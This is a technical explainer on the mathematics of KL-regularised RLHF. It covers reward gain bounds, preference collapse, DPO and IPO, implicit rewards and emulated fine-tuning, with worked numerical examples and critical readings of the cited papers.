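Monteiro Paes and colleagues overstate their result when they say it disproves the older square-root rule. Suppose the rewards of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution with variance v. The target's average reward then exceeds the reference's by v/β, and both divergences equal v/(2β²). Both the new formula and the square-root rule, in the form √(2v · KL), give this gain. They are compatible because β appears in the new formula and changes from one point to the next on the curve of gain against KL.

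The rule is only approximate for other rewards. It is fairly accurate in the running example, where the gain divided by √KL is 0.97 at β = 5, 1.04 at β = 1, 1.06 at β = 0.5 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. It is much less accurate when good responses are rare. If one response in a thousand earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the ratio is 0.16 when β is set so that a tenth of the target's responses succeed, and it approaches 0.38 as the share that succeed nears one. The rule therefore partly explains the square-root pattern in training, though Bai and colleagues observed that pattern at successive stages of training rather than at exact solutions for different values of β.

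The gain also equals the covariance, over the reference's responses, between r(y) and exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Developers can therefore estimate it before training, using samples from the reference and their rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough. Small values of β require more samples because a few high-reward ones then dominate the estimate.

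They used this method to plot the highest possible reward at each KL divergence for a 1-billion-parameter model on summarisation and a 7-billion-parameter model on a safety task. PPO and GRPO remained well below this limit throughout, even after extensive tuning. Best-of-N, which draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to it. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, because the theoretical limit allows a separate ideal distribution for each prompt, whereas a trained network uses the same weights for all prompts. The gap still shows that a model trained with RLHF can approximate its target poorly.

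### Preference collapse

Even a model that reaches its target exactly may not reflect people's preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a model should give responses in proportion to exp(r), so that its odds of giving one response rather than another match the odds that people prefer that response. They call this preference matching. In the running example, it would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, whereas RLHF at β = 1 gives C only 0.343.

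The odds formula contains both causes of the mismatch. Suppose 51% of people prefer one response to another and the reference produces the two equally often. The tuned model produces the more popular one 51% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1, and 98% at β = 0.01. If the reference produces the popular response nine times as often as the other, the tuned model produces it 90% of the time even at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority's choice almost disappears, preference collapse. Better reward data wouldn't prevent it, since the calculation already assumes a perfect reward.

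Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to remove the reference model from the KL penalty. The penalty combines a bonus for entropy (a measure of how spread out the model's responses are) with a term that favours responses likely under the reference model. Keeping only the entropy bonus, with a weight of one, makes preference matching the exact solution. They prove that no other regulariser achieves this, except by adding terms that don't affect the solution.

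In practice this produced unreadable text. For OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, perplexity, which is high when a model assigns text a low probability, was 2,344 under the new method and about 7 under ordinary RLHF. For Llama-2-7B the difference was much smaller, 7.15 against 5.48. The likely cause is the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows some 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. Even if each gibberish string gets a tiny weight, their combined weight can exceed that of all the sensible text.

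Xiao and colleagues solved this by adding a heavy penalty for meaningless responses. The revised objective changes the reference model instead of removing it. It is equivalent to KL-regularised RLHF at β = 1 with an artificial reference that gives equal weight to all meaningful responses and almost none to the rest. With this objective, divergence from the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

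Whether a model should match preference rates depends on the prompt. Xiao and colleagues want models to match them only where the answer is a matter of opinion. For factual questions, matching would reproduce the labelers' mistakes at the rate they made them. Comparison data also doesn't always show whether a minority choice reflects a mistake or a real difference in taste, so it is a poor guide to which minority choices deserve protection.

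### Loss of diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues make the broader criticism that, under common settings, successful training makes a model lose diversity because the target distribution itself is concentrated on a few responses.

Part of their argument concerns small values of β, such as 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 between two responses with equal reference probability makes the higher-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as likely. A learned reward almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so the target distribution concentrates on one response even among those that people would judge equally good.

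*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that a KL penalty prevents collapse. It proves this for references that give every response some probability, because every response keeps a non-zero probability under the target. Both results are correct, because a non-zero probability can be too small to make a practical difference, as 10⁻⁴³ is. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to GX-Chen and colleagues. It attributes the collapse to the pursuit of average reward and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

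The argument also covers equal rewards, as in mathematics training where every correct answer scores 1 and every wrong one 0. Suppose the reference gives one correct solution 15% of the time, a different correct solution 1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. For any β, the target keeps the two correct solutions at their reference odds of 15 to 1, so as β approaches zero, their probabilities approach about 94% and 6%. Switching to a forward KL penalty doesn't help the rarer solution, because that penalty also preserves the reference odds between equally rewarded responses.

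This second case probably shouldn't be called collapse. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reserves the term for a narrowing of the distribution among correct solutions, and counts the movement of probability from wrong answers to right ones as successful learning. By that definition, the example shows no collapse, because the odds between the correct solutions are still 15 to 1. The rarer solution is also six times as common as before. GX-Chen and colleagues set a higher standard, under which every high-reward response should have a high probability. Their result shows that KL-regularised training doesn't correct a lopsided reference, not that it makes the imbalance worse.

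Real training can still narrow the range of correct solutions, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation. If the network can't represent the target π* exactly, the optimum is the distribution with the smallest KL(π‖π*) among those it can represent. At β = 0.001 in the example above, a model that keeps both correct solutions but is wrong 1% of the time has a divergence of about 10 nats from the target. A model that always gives the common correct solution has a divergence of only 0.065 nats. The optimum is therefore the collapsed model, even though the target is not collapsed. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

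GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target with a method called MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation). The developer sets a threshold for good responses and picks the good response z with the highest reference probability. Every other good response y receives the reward r(z) + β · log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)), which exactly offsets its lower reference probability. In the running example, with a threshold of 1 and β = 1, B and C each get a probability of 0.366 and A gets 0.269. The researchers report that MARA improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules.

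MARA discards the differences between B and C in reward and reference probability, so it depends heavily on the threshold. If a faulty reward places a bad response above the threshold, that response becomes as likely as the good ones, however rare it was under the reference model.

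## Reading a reward out of a fine-tuned model

The formula for the target distribution starts from a reward and gives a model, but it also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward, as in the proof of the formula for reward gain, gives:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute with access to both models, since it requires only the probability each assigns to the response. The second is infeasible to compute because it contains a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so comparisons between them can't determine it anyway. The first term, computed for a tuned model π_ft, is that model's implicit reward.

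In the running example at β = 1, the target distribution has implicit rewards of −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23 for A, B and C. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each reduced by log Z = 0.77.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this inversion to train a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so β · log Z(x) cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. Substituting the inverted formula into the logistic loss for reward models gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

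loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here π is the model in training, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Training needs a fixed set of comparisons and the probabilities of the two responses under π and the reference model. It doesn't need a reward model or any new samples.

For each comparison, the gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It is weighted by β times one minus the probability that the implicit rewards currently assign to the person's choice. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. Training usually starts from a copy of the reference, where all implicit rewards are zero and every choice has a predicted probability of one half. In the running example, the updates favouring C and those favouring A cancel when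 the gap in implicit reward reaches 2, as they do for a separate reward model. At β = 1, this gap raises the odds of C against A from 0.17 to 1.23, as in the target distribution. At β = 0.1, the same gap requires the log-ratios to differ by 20, which multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO by training GPT-2 models to complete film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's scores as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. This fits the later finding by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that PPO stays well below the theoretical limit. In summarisation, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters.

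The DPO loss constrains a model less than the KL-regularised objective does. Suppose the comparisons cover responses A and B but never C. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when B is 1.36 times as likely as A, whatever the probability of C, so a model that gives C a probability of 0.9 can have the same loss as one that gives it 0.1. PPO would penalise the first model heavily because it measures the divergence on the model's own samples, whereas DPO never samples from the model. Raheja and Pochhi make the related point that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. Starting from the reference and stopping early probably limits the drift in practice.

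The same freedom helps explain why the probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show that the average implicit reward over the reference's own responses equals −β · KL(π_ref‖π). This average is zero at the start and negative once the model has moved away from the reference. In the running example, it reaches −0.27 at the target for β = 1. If the reference comes from supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, those responses resemble its samples, so their average implicit reward should fall as well. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses declined while the gap between them grew. Without the supervised stage, the preferred responses kept positive implicit rewards. As responses in the data lose probability,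 responses outside it gain probability, which they warn could cause overfitting.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, criticise DPO's weighting for a different reason. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response 20 times as likely as the preferred one, and training has reduced this to 2.7 times. At β = 1, the preferred response's implicit reward is already higher by 2, so the weight has fallen to 0.119 although the model still produces the rejected response more often. They call this premature satisfaction. It could affect many comparisons. In the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, the rejected response was more likely than the preferred one in about 45% of pairs, even under the best-aligned of the three references they tested.

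DPO's behaviour is correct under the KL-regularised objective, though. In the running example, people prefer C to B, but the target distribution at β = 1 still makes B slightly more likely. A developer who wants the preferred response to be more likely than the alternative has to lower β or change the objective. Several newer methods alter or remove DPO's reference term for this purpose.

### When preferences are nearly certain

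In 2023, Azar and colleagues objected that DPO can overfit when people's preferences are certain or nearly certain. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises their objection as saying that DPO then fits the comparisons at the expense of the KL penalty. The cause is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward gap between two responses is the log of the preference odds. The gap is 4.6 if 99% of people prefer one response, 9.2 if 99.99% do, and infinite if everyone does. An infinite gap divided by β is still infinite, so the rejected response's probability goes to zero relative to the preferred one's, however large the penalty.

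With only one label per pair, every recorded preference looks certain, even where people would have split 60 to 40, so the loss keeps favouring a wider reward gap between the two responses. A separately trained reward model has the same loss and the same tendency, but its developers stop training it at some point, and the KL penalty then works against finite rewards. DPO combines the two stages, so if training continues, the gap may be limited only by the network's tendency to treat similar prompts alike.

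The proposed repair, identity preference optimisation (IPO), belongs to a family of objectives that Azar and colleagues defined:

maximise over π: E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′ | x))] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The response y comes from the model in training, y′ comes from a fixed distribution, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that using the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), gives the same optimum as DPO if Bradley–Terry holds. The log-odds have no upper limit, whereas IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, which can't exceed one and doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model.

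The corresponding loss on a comparison is a squared error:

loss = (log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β))²

Widening the gap between the log-ratios in favour of the preferred response always lowers the DPO loss, whereas the IPO loss rises once the gap exceeds 1/(2β). If a share p of people prefer the first response, their choices push the gap one way and everyone else's push it the other, so the IPO loss is smallest at a gap of (p − ½)/β. The table compares the two methods for a single pair at β = 1.

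| Share preferring the response | Gap in log-ratio, DPO | Gap in log-ratio, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 88.1% | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 0.50 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

For other values of β, both gaps are these figures divided by β, so IPO can still have a large effect when β is small. At β = 0.1, a unanimous preference multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. IPO's exact solution has the same exponential form as the Nash equilibrium described earlier, with win rates in place of rewards. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback* notes that an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD.

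Azar and colleagues supported the argument with a small synthetic problem on which DPO could overfit and IPO did not. But IPO hardly distinguishes a 99% preference from a 99.99% one, which could matter if the rejected response is dangerous. *Preference as Reward* also points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but doesn't keep each probability close to the reference's. A response that never appears in the comparisons can gain probability as easily as it can under DPO.

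### Every tuned model has an implicit reward

An implicit reward exists for a model trained with DPO, IPO, PPO, supervised fine-tuning or any other method. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* shows this by treating β · log(π_ft/π_ref) as the reward in the formula for the target distribution:

π_ref(y|x) · exp(log[π_ft(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]) = π_ft(y|x)

The result already sums to one, so Z is 1 and the tuned model is the exact solution for this reward. This requires only that the reference give some probability to everything the tuned model can produce. Rafailov and colleagues prove in their DPO paper that, among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has Z = 1, and that one is the implicit reward.

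This identity holds for any two models that meet the requirement, so it provides no evidence that training optimised the reward. In the running example, the model that gives A, B and C a probability of one third each has implicit rewards of −0.59, 0.11 and 1.20 at β = 1. A developer could have produced this model by supervised fine-tuning on examples in which contractors wrote the three responses equally often. C would then have the highest implicit reward because the contractors wrote it much more often than the reference model would generate it, whether or not people preferred it.

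The implicit reward also includes side effects of training. If fine-tuning on English conversations damaged a model's Portuguese, good Portuguese answers would have low implicit rewards even though nobody had judged them.

The identity also holds for every positive β. Doubling β doubles the implicit reward, and the same tuned model is still the exact solution. Researchers therefore can't tell from the two models how strong the penalty was in training, or whether there was one. To find out whether an implicit reward measures what people want, they have to test its rankings against human choices that weren't used in training.

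### The implicit reward depends on the reference

Suppose someone has the tuned model from the running example but divides its probabilities by those of the wrong reference model, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| | Tuned model | Its own reference | Implicit reward | Wrong reference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.279 | 0.6 | −0.77 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.379 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
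| C | 0.343 | 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.5 | −0.38 |

Using the wrong reference reverses the ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the correct implicit rewards predict that people prefer C to A 88.1% of the time, while the rewards computed with the wrong reference predict 33%. The error in each response's reward is β · log(π_ref/π_wrong), where π_wrong is the reference used by mistake. This error is 1.10 for A, 0 for B and −1.61 for C. C's reward is low because the wrong reference produces C often, which has nothing to do with training making C less likely.

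Ranking responses by the tuned model's probability alone amounts to using a reference that gives every response the same probability. In the running example, this puts B first, C second and A last. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, after DPO training, rankings by implicit reward and by probability agree only about half the time.

The choice of reference also matters when both candidate references come from the same developer. Meta trained its Llama-2-chat models with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF, so the log-ratio between a chat model and the pre-trained model is the sum of two log-ratios, one for each stage. Only the log-ratio for the RLHF stage would estimate the reward from that stage, and computing it requires the supervised model. A value such as 1.23 means little unless the reference is named, and the reference also needs to be named when emulated fine-tuning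 adds the log-ratio to another model's log-probabilities.

### Reading the reward one token at a time

Because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, an implicit reward might show which parts of the response are good. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues work out what the individual terms mean. They treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state in which the model takes it. When the reward comes only at the end, the value V of a partial response is β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference might complete it. Before the first token, V is β · log Z. If the tuned model is the exact solution, each token satisfies:

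β · log[π*(token)/π_ref(token)] = reward for the token + V(after) − V(before)

Both probabilities are conditional on the text so far. Reinforcement learning researchers call the right-hand side the token's advantage, which measures how the value of choosing the token compares with the value expected before the choice.

For example, suppose β = 1 and A is "No", B is "Yes, usually" and C is "Yes, always", with one token per word. The reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then break down as follows.

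| Token | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.6 | 0.279 | −0.77 |
| "Yes" | 0.4 | 0.721 | 0.59 |
| "usually", after "Yes" | 0.75 | 0.525 | −0.36 |
| "always", after "Yes" | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.64 |

The log-ratios for "Yes" and "usually" add up to 0.23, the implicit reward of B. "Usually" has a negative score even though it completes a response that is better than the reference's average. After "Yes", the value is 1.36 because the model might still produce C, which has a reward of 2. Choosing "usually" rules out C and gives a reward of 1. A token's score therefore depends on the alternatives still available as well as on the quality of the response.

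This reading assumes that training reached the exact solution, and the paper's version for DPO also assumes that people's choices follow Bradley–Terry for the total reward of each response. Even then, we can't tell from the scores where in a response the reward was earned. We can take any function of the text so far and add its change at each token to that token's reward without changing the exact solution or the predicted choices. The advantages are therefore one of many equivalent ways to divide a response's reward among its tokens. The paper also proves a token-level version of the identity above, in which any language model's logits are the optimal values for some token-level reward.

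The evidence that the scores are useful is mostly qualitative. In the main example, a Reddit user had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job, and a correct summary was altered to say $250,000 and a management position. The token scores of a DPO-trained model identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. The scores divide out the reference model's probabilities, so they don't simply measure how unlikely the text was under the reference model.

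The team also tested the value reading with beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial responses at each step instead of one. In theory, searching for likely text under the exact solution is the same as searching for text with a high penalised reward. Keeping five partial responses improved GPT-4-judged win rates by 10–15% on 256 summarisation prompts. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and the win rates worse, which the team interprets as over-optimising an imperfect reward.

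### How well implicit rewards generalise

DPO and ordinary reward modelling can use the same comparisons, loss and starting network. Lin, Seto and colleagues tested whether the two methods produce equally accurate rewards in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). They took three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model from each on one of three preference datasets. They then measured how often each reward ranked the preferred response higher, on held-out data from the same source and on five other datasets.

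| Average accuracy | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| Other datasets | 66.3% | 63.5% |

The two rewards were equally accurate on familiar data, but the explicit reward was better in over 90% of the comparisons on other datasets. The largest drop in accuracy was 7%. But with a 2-billion-parameter model trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the implicit reward was about one point better on two of the five other datasets. It also averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, while the explicit reward averaged 56.3%.

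Lin and colleagues then used each kind of reward to label new responses for further rounds of DPO. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one, up from 10.1% after the initial DPO training.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to generate them. This contradicts an explanation in the literature that implicit reward models have a harder task because they must learn to do both. To separate right answers from wrong ones by a reward gap of δ, a model only has to raise the odds of right answers by a factor of exp(δ/β). For a gap of 0.5 at β = 0.1, the factor is about 148, so a right answer that the reference model produces once in a billion samples can remain extremely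 rare.

They confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a network once and are easy to check but hard to find. After a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on correct and incorrect routes, its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward. However, the same model generated no correct routes.

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to implicit reward models' greater dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit reward is built from the probabilities of particular tokens. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, raising that of "yes" leaves less for "certainly", although the two mean almost the same. In a simplified setting with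 fixed representations and one-token responses, they proved that an implicit reward model never does better than chance on tokens absent from its training data.

The effect was extreme in a controlled experiment. The researchers wrote four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, and trained models from several families to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still perfect, but the implicit rewards ranked agreement above disagreement only about 2% of the time.

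With six models trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit rewards were more accurate than the implicit ones when the researchers paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, the implicit rewards did as well or better. This partly conflicts with Lin and colleagues, who found that the implicit reward was also worse when the subject changed from Reddit posts to news articles. News summaries differ in wording as well as subject, so sensitivity to wording might explain both results.

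Both groups trained their implicit reward models directly on comparisons, so their figures are only indirect evidence about the log-ratio of a chat model trained with supervised fine-tuning or PPO. The sensitivity to wording is more likely to apply to such a model too, because it comes from computing a reward from token probabilities.

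## Emulated fine-tuning, or applying one model's reward to another

An implicit reward is defined by a tuned model and its reference, and applying it to that same reference only gives the tuned model back. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues applied the reward implied by a small chat model to a different reference, a much larger pre-trained model, to approximate what fine-tuning the large model would have produced. They call this method emulated fine-tuning (EFT).

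### The formula

EFT uses the formula for the target distribution, with a large pre-trained model π_large as the reference and the small model's implicit reward, β · log[π_ft/π_ref], as r. Here π_ft is the small tuned model and π_ref is the same small model before tuning. As before, β cancels and the exponential undoes the logarithm:

π_EFT(y|x) = π_large(y|x) · [π_ft(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] / Z(x)

Since β no longer appears, we don't need to know what penalty the small model's developers used, or whether they used one. When the models differ in size, the two reference models don't cancel, so Z is no longer 1 and the products need rescaling.

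Suppose a larger reference model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the three responses in the running example. The small tuned model is the earlier target distribution at β = 1.

| | Large reference | Small tuned ÷ small reference | Product | EFT probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.464 | 0.093 | 0.042 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.262 | 0.379 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.5 | 3.430 | 1.715 | 0.784 |

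These probabilities are exactly the optimum of RLHF on the large model with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, because the small tuned model in the example is the exact solution for those rewards. Real tuned models are not exact solutions, and fine-tuning a large model on the same data would also teach it a somewhat different reward. EFT therefore carries over whatever the small model's training changed, including its mistakes.

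The large reference has the same probabilities here as the "wrong reference" that replaced the small reference in the denominator in the previous section. Making the same replacement in the EFT formula would cancel the large model and return the small tuned model.

Mitchell and colleagues use "up-scaling" to mean combining a large reference model with a small model's reward, and "down-scaling" to mean combining a small reference model with a large model's reward. Down-scaling is useful only as an experiment, because it requires the large tuned model, and anyone who has that model can sample from it directly with less compute.

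### One decoding step

There are too many possible responses to compute Z, so EFT applies the formula one token at a time. At each step, the program runs the three models on the same text, which is the prompt plus the response so far. For every token in the vocabulary, it adds the log-probabilities under the large reference and the small tuned model and subtracts the log-probability under the small reference. It then raises e to the power of each result, divides by the total over the vocabulary, and picks a token at random from the resulting distribution. (Normalising at each token only approximates the formula for whole responses, an error that the next section works out.)

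Mitchell and colleagues illustrate a step with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The probabilities below are made up to fit their description and assume a three-token vocabulary.

| Next token | Large reference | Small reference | Small tuned | EFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Another city | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 1955 (his birth year) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

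For "Paris", the sum of logs is −0.511 − 0.734 + 1.386 = 0.141, and e^0.141 is 1.152. The other two tokens come to 0.192 and 0.024, and dividing by the total of 1.368 gives "Paris" a probability of 0.84. Tuning multiplied the small model's probability for each city by 1.92 and for the year by 0.08, so the model learned to answer with a place but not which city is right. The large reference makes Paris six times as likely as the other city, and the EFT distribution keeps those odds because both cities are multiplied by the same factor.

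A program can also add and subtract the raw logits, because they differ from log-probabilities by a constant for each model, which the final normalisation removes.

### Separating pre-training from fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues developed EFT mainly to find out what a model gains from scaling up pre-training and what it gains from scaling up fine-tuning. They used three families of open models.

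| Family | Pre-trained models | Tuned models | Method of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 7 and 65 billion parameters | Vicuna, 7 and 33 billion | Supervised, on conversations that users of ChatGPT had shared |
| Llama-2 | 7 and 70 billion | Llama-2-chat, 7 and 70 billion | Supervised, then RLHF |
| Falcon | 7 and 180 billion | Falcon instruct/chat, 7 and 180 billion | Supervised, on shared chatbot conversations |

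Only the Llama-2 models had gone through RLHF. For the other two families, the "reward" is only the one that can be defined for any tuned model. The Llama-1 comparison is also uneven, because no Vicuna model matched the 65-billion-parameter reference in size. The paper lists no pre-trained model of 33 billion parameters, so it is unclear which reference the larger Vicuna's reward used.

The team drew 256 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dialogues (Anthropic-HH), which are mostly everyday requests, and 256 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of science, history and other subjects. They generated responses to each prompt with the small tuned model, the large tuned model, and the up-scaled and down-scaled combinations. GPT-4 measured factuality by counting the errors in each response, and helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical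 user would be completely satisfied with it.

In the results below, 0 is the score of the small tuned model and 1 is the score of the large tuned model.

| Family and prompts | Up-scaling: factuality | Up-scaling: helpfulness | Down-scaling: factuality | Down-scaling: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, HH | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Llama-2, HH | 1.04 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Falcon, HH | 0.58 | 0.25 | −2.39 | 0.67 |
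| Llama-1, ELI5 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2, ELI5 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Falcon, ELI5 | 0.58 | 0.39 | −1.53 | 0.64 |

On average, up-scaling recovered 67% of the improvement in factuality between the small and large tuned models, but only 30% of the improvement in helpfulness. Down-scaling recovered 73% of the improvement in helpfulness. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that larger pre-training mainly adds factual knowledge and that larger fine-tuning mainly makes responses more helpful. The helpfulness finding held in all six tests, and the factuality finding held in all but Llama-1 on ELI5.

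The published average for factuality under down-scaling is 0.31, but that counts Falcon's two negative scores as zero. The plain average is −0.35. The correction supports the main conclusion, because it means that larger fine-tuning alone did not improve factuality overall. It also makes down-scaling look worse than the published chart does, because the down-scaled Falcon made more errors than the 7-billion-parameter chat model alone. One possible reason is that the large model's reward favours detailed, confident answers, and the small reference model lacks the facts such answers need. The size of the negative scores is hard to interpret, because the scale divides by the difference between the two Falcon chat models, and a small difference would inflate the scores. The team also had to run the 180-billion-parameter Falcon models at reduced numerical precision for this test.

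Up-scaling improved both measures in every test, so the small model's reward carried over to a reference model 9 to 26 times its size. It carried over better than the previous section's results on implicit rewards would suggest, since Razin and colleagues found that such rewards depend heavily on exact wording, and a large model may word its answers differently from a small one.

### Checking GPT-4 against people

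All of these factuality scores depend on GPT-4's ability to count errors. To test that ability, the team took 100 ELI5 prompts with responses from Falcon-40b-instruct, which they chose because GPT-4 found errors in about half its answers. Paid annotators and GPT-4 each judged whether a response contained any factual error. They agreed 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

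The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77%, with a standard error of 7.8 points. They conclude that GPT-4 is much more accurate than annotators working under time pressure. That seems right, but 30 cases leave a wide margin of error, roughly 62% to 92%, and the researchers supplied the deciding labels themselves. They did not report checking the cases where GPT-4 and the annotators agreed. If both were always right in those cases, GPT-4's accuracy would be about 91%, so that is an upper estimate. The check did not cover helpfulness.

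### Mixing two rewards

Since EFT adds the reward during sampling, a developer can change the reward without retraining anything. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on the conflict between being helpful and being harmless, which arises with requests like "How can I steal my neighbor's guitars?" They used DPO to train two models from Llama-2-7B, one on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and the other on its comparisons for harmlessness. They then sampled with a weighted average of the two implicit rewards:

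r = λ · r_help + (1 − λ) · r_safe

The weight λ ranges from 0, where only harmlessness counts, to 1, where only helpfulness does. If the reference is the original 7-billion-parameter model, it cancels out of the formula, leaving a geometric mixture of the two tuned models, π_help^λ · π_safe^(1−λ), rescaled to sum to one. If the reference is the 70-billion-parameter model, the original 7-billion-parameter model does not cancel, and each step requires one pass of the large model and three of small ones.

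Changing λ shifted the responses smoothly between helpfulness and harmlessness, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The up-scaled version was more helpful for a given share of harmful responses. A single model trained with RLHF has one fixed trade-off between the two aims, and changing it would normally require retraining.

### Changing the weight of the large model

Putting the terms of the EFT formula in a different order gives another way to read it:

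log π_EFT = log π_ft + (log π_large − log π_ref) + constant

The small tuned model is now the starting point, and the difference between the two pre-trained models corrects it. This difference can become very large for tokens to which the small reference gives almost no probability, which are also the tokens whose probabilities the models estimate worst. To guard against this, Mitchell and colleagues tried correcting the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities under the small tuned model add up to more than a threshold p, and leaving the rest uncorrected.

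| Threshold p | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

"An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models" reports a mild improvement from truncation, but its table hardly supports this, because errors fell at one threshold and rose at the other two. If the test used 256 prompts like the others, the drop was about three errors. The more useful result is that EFT did well without truncation, so extreme ratios were not a serious problem for Llama-2.

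They also tried multiplying the correction by a weight w. Any w above 1 exaggerates the difference between the large and small references. The target distribution keeps the same reward, but its large reference is replaced by an artificial one proportional to π_large^w · π_ref^(1−w). In the running example, w = 1.5 gives a reference of 0.075, 0.196 and 0.729, which is further from the small reference than the large model is.

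On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, this helped considerably.

| Llama-2 model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 7B chat | 12.8% |
| 70B pre-trained | 20.7% |
| Up-scaled, w = 1 | 22.0% |
| Up-scaled, w = 1.2 | 24.4% |
| Up-scaled, w = 1.5 | 25.6% |
| 70B chat | 28.0% |

At w = 1.5, the combination closed 84% of the gap between the two chat models. However, the large pre-trained model alone closed about half of it, and ordinary up-scaling solved only about two more problems than that model did. On ELI5 questions, weights above 1 reduced both factual errors and helpfulness, though helpfulness stayed above the small chat model's.

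### The cost of running three models

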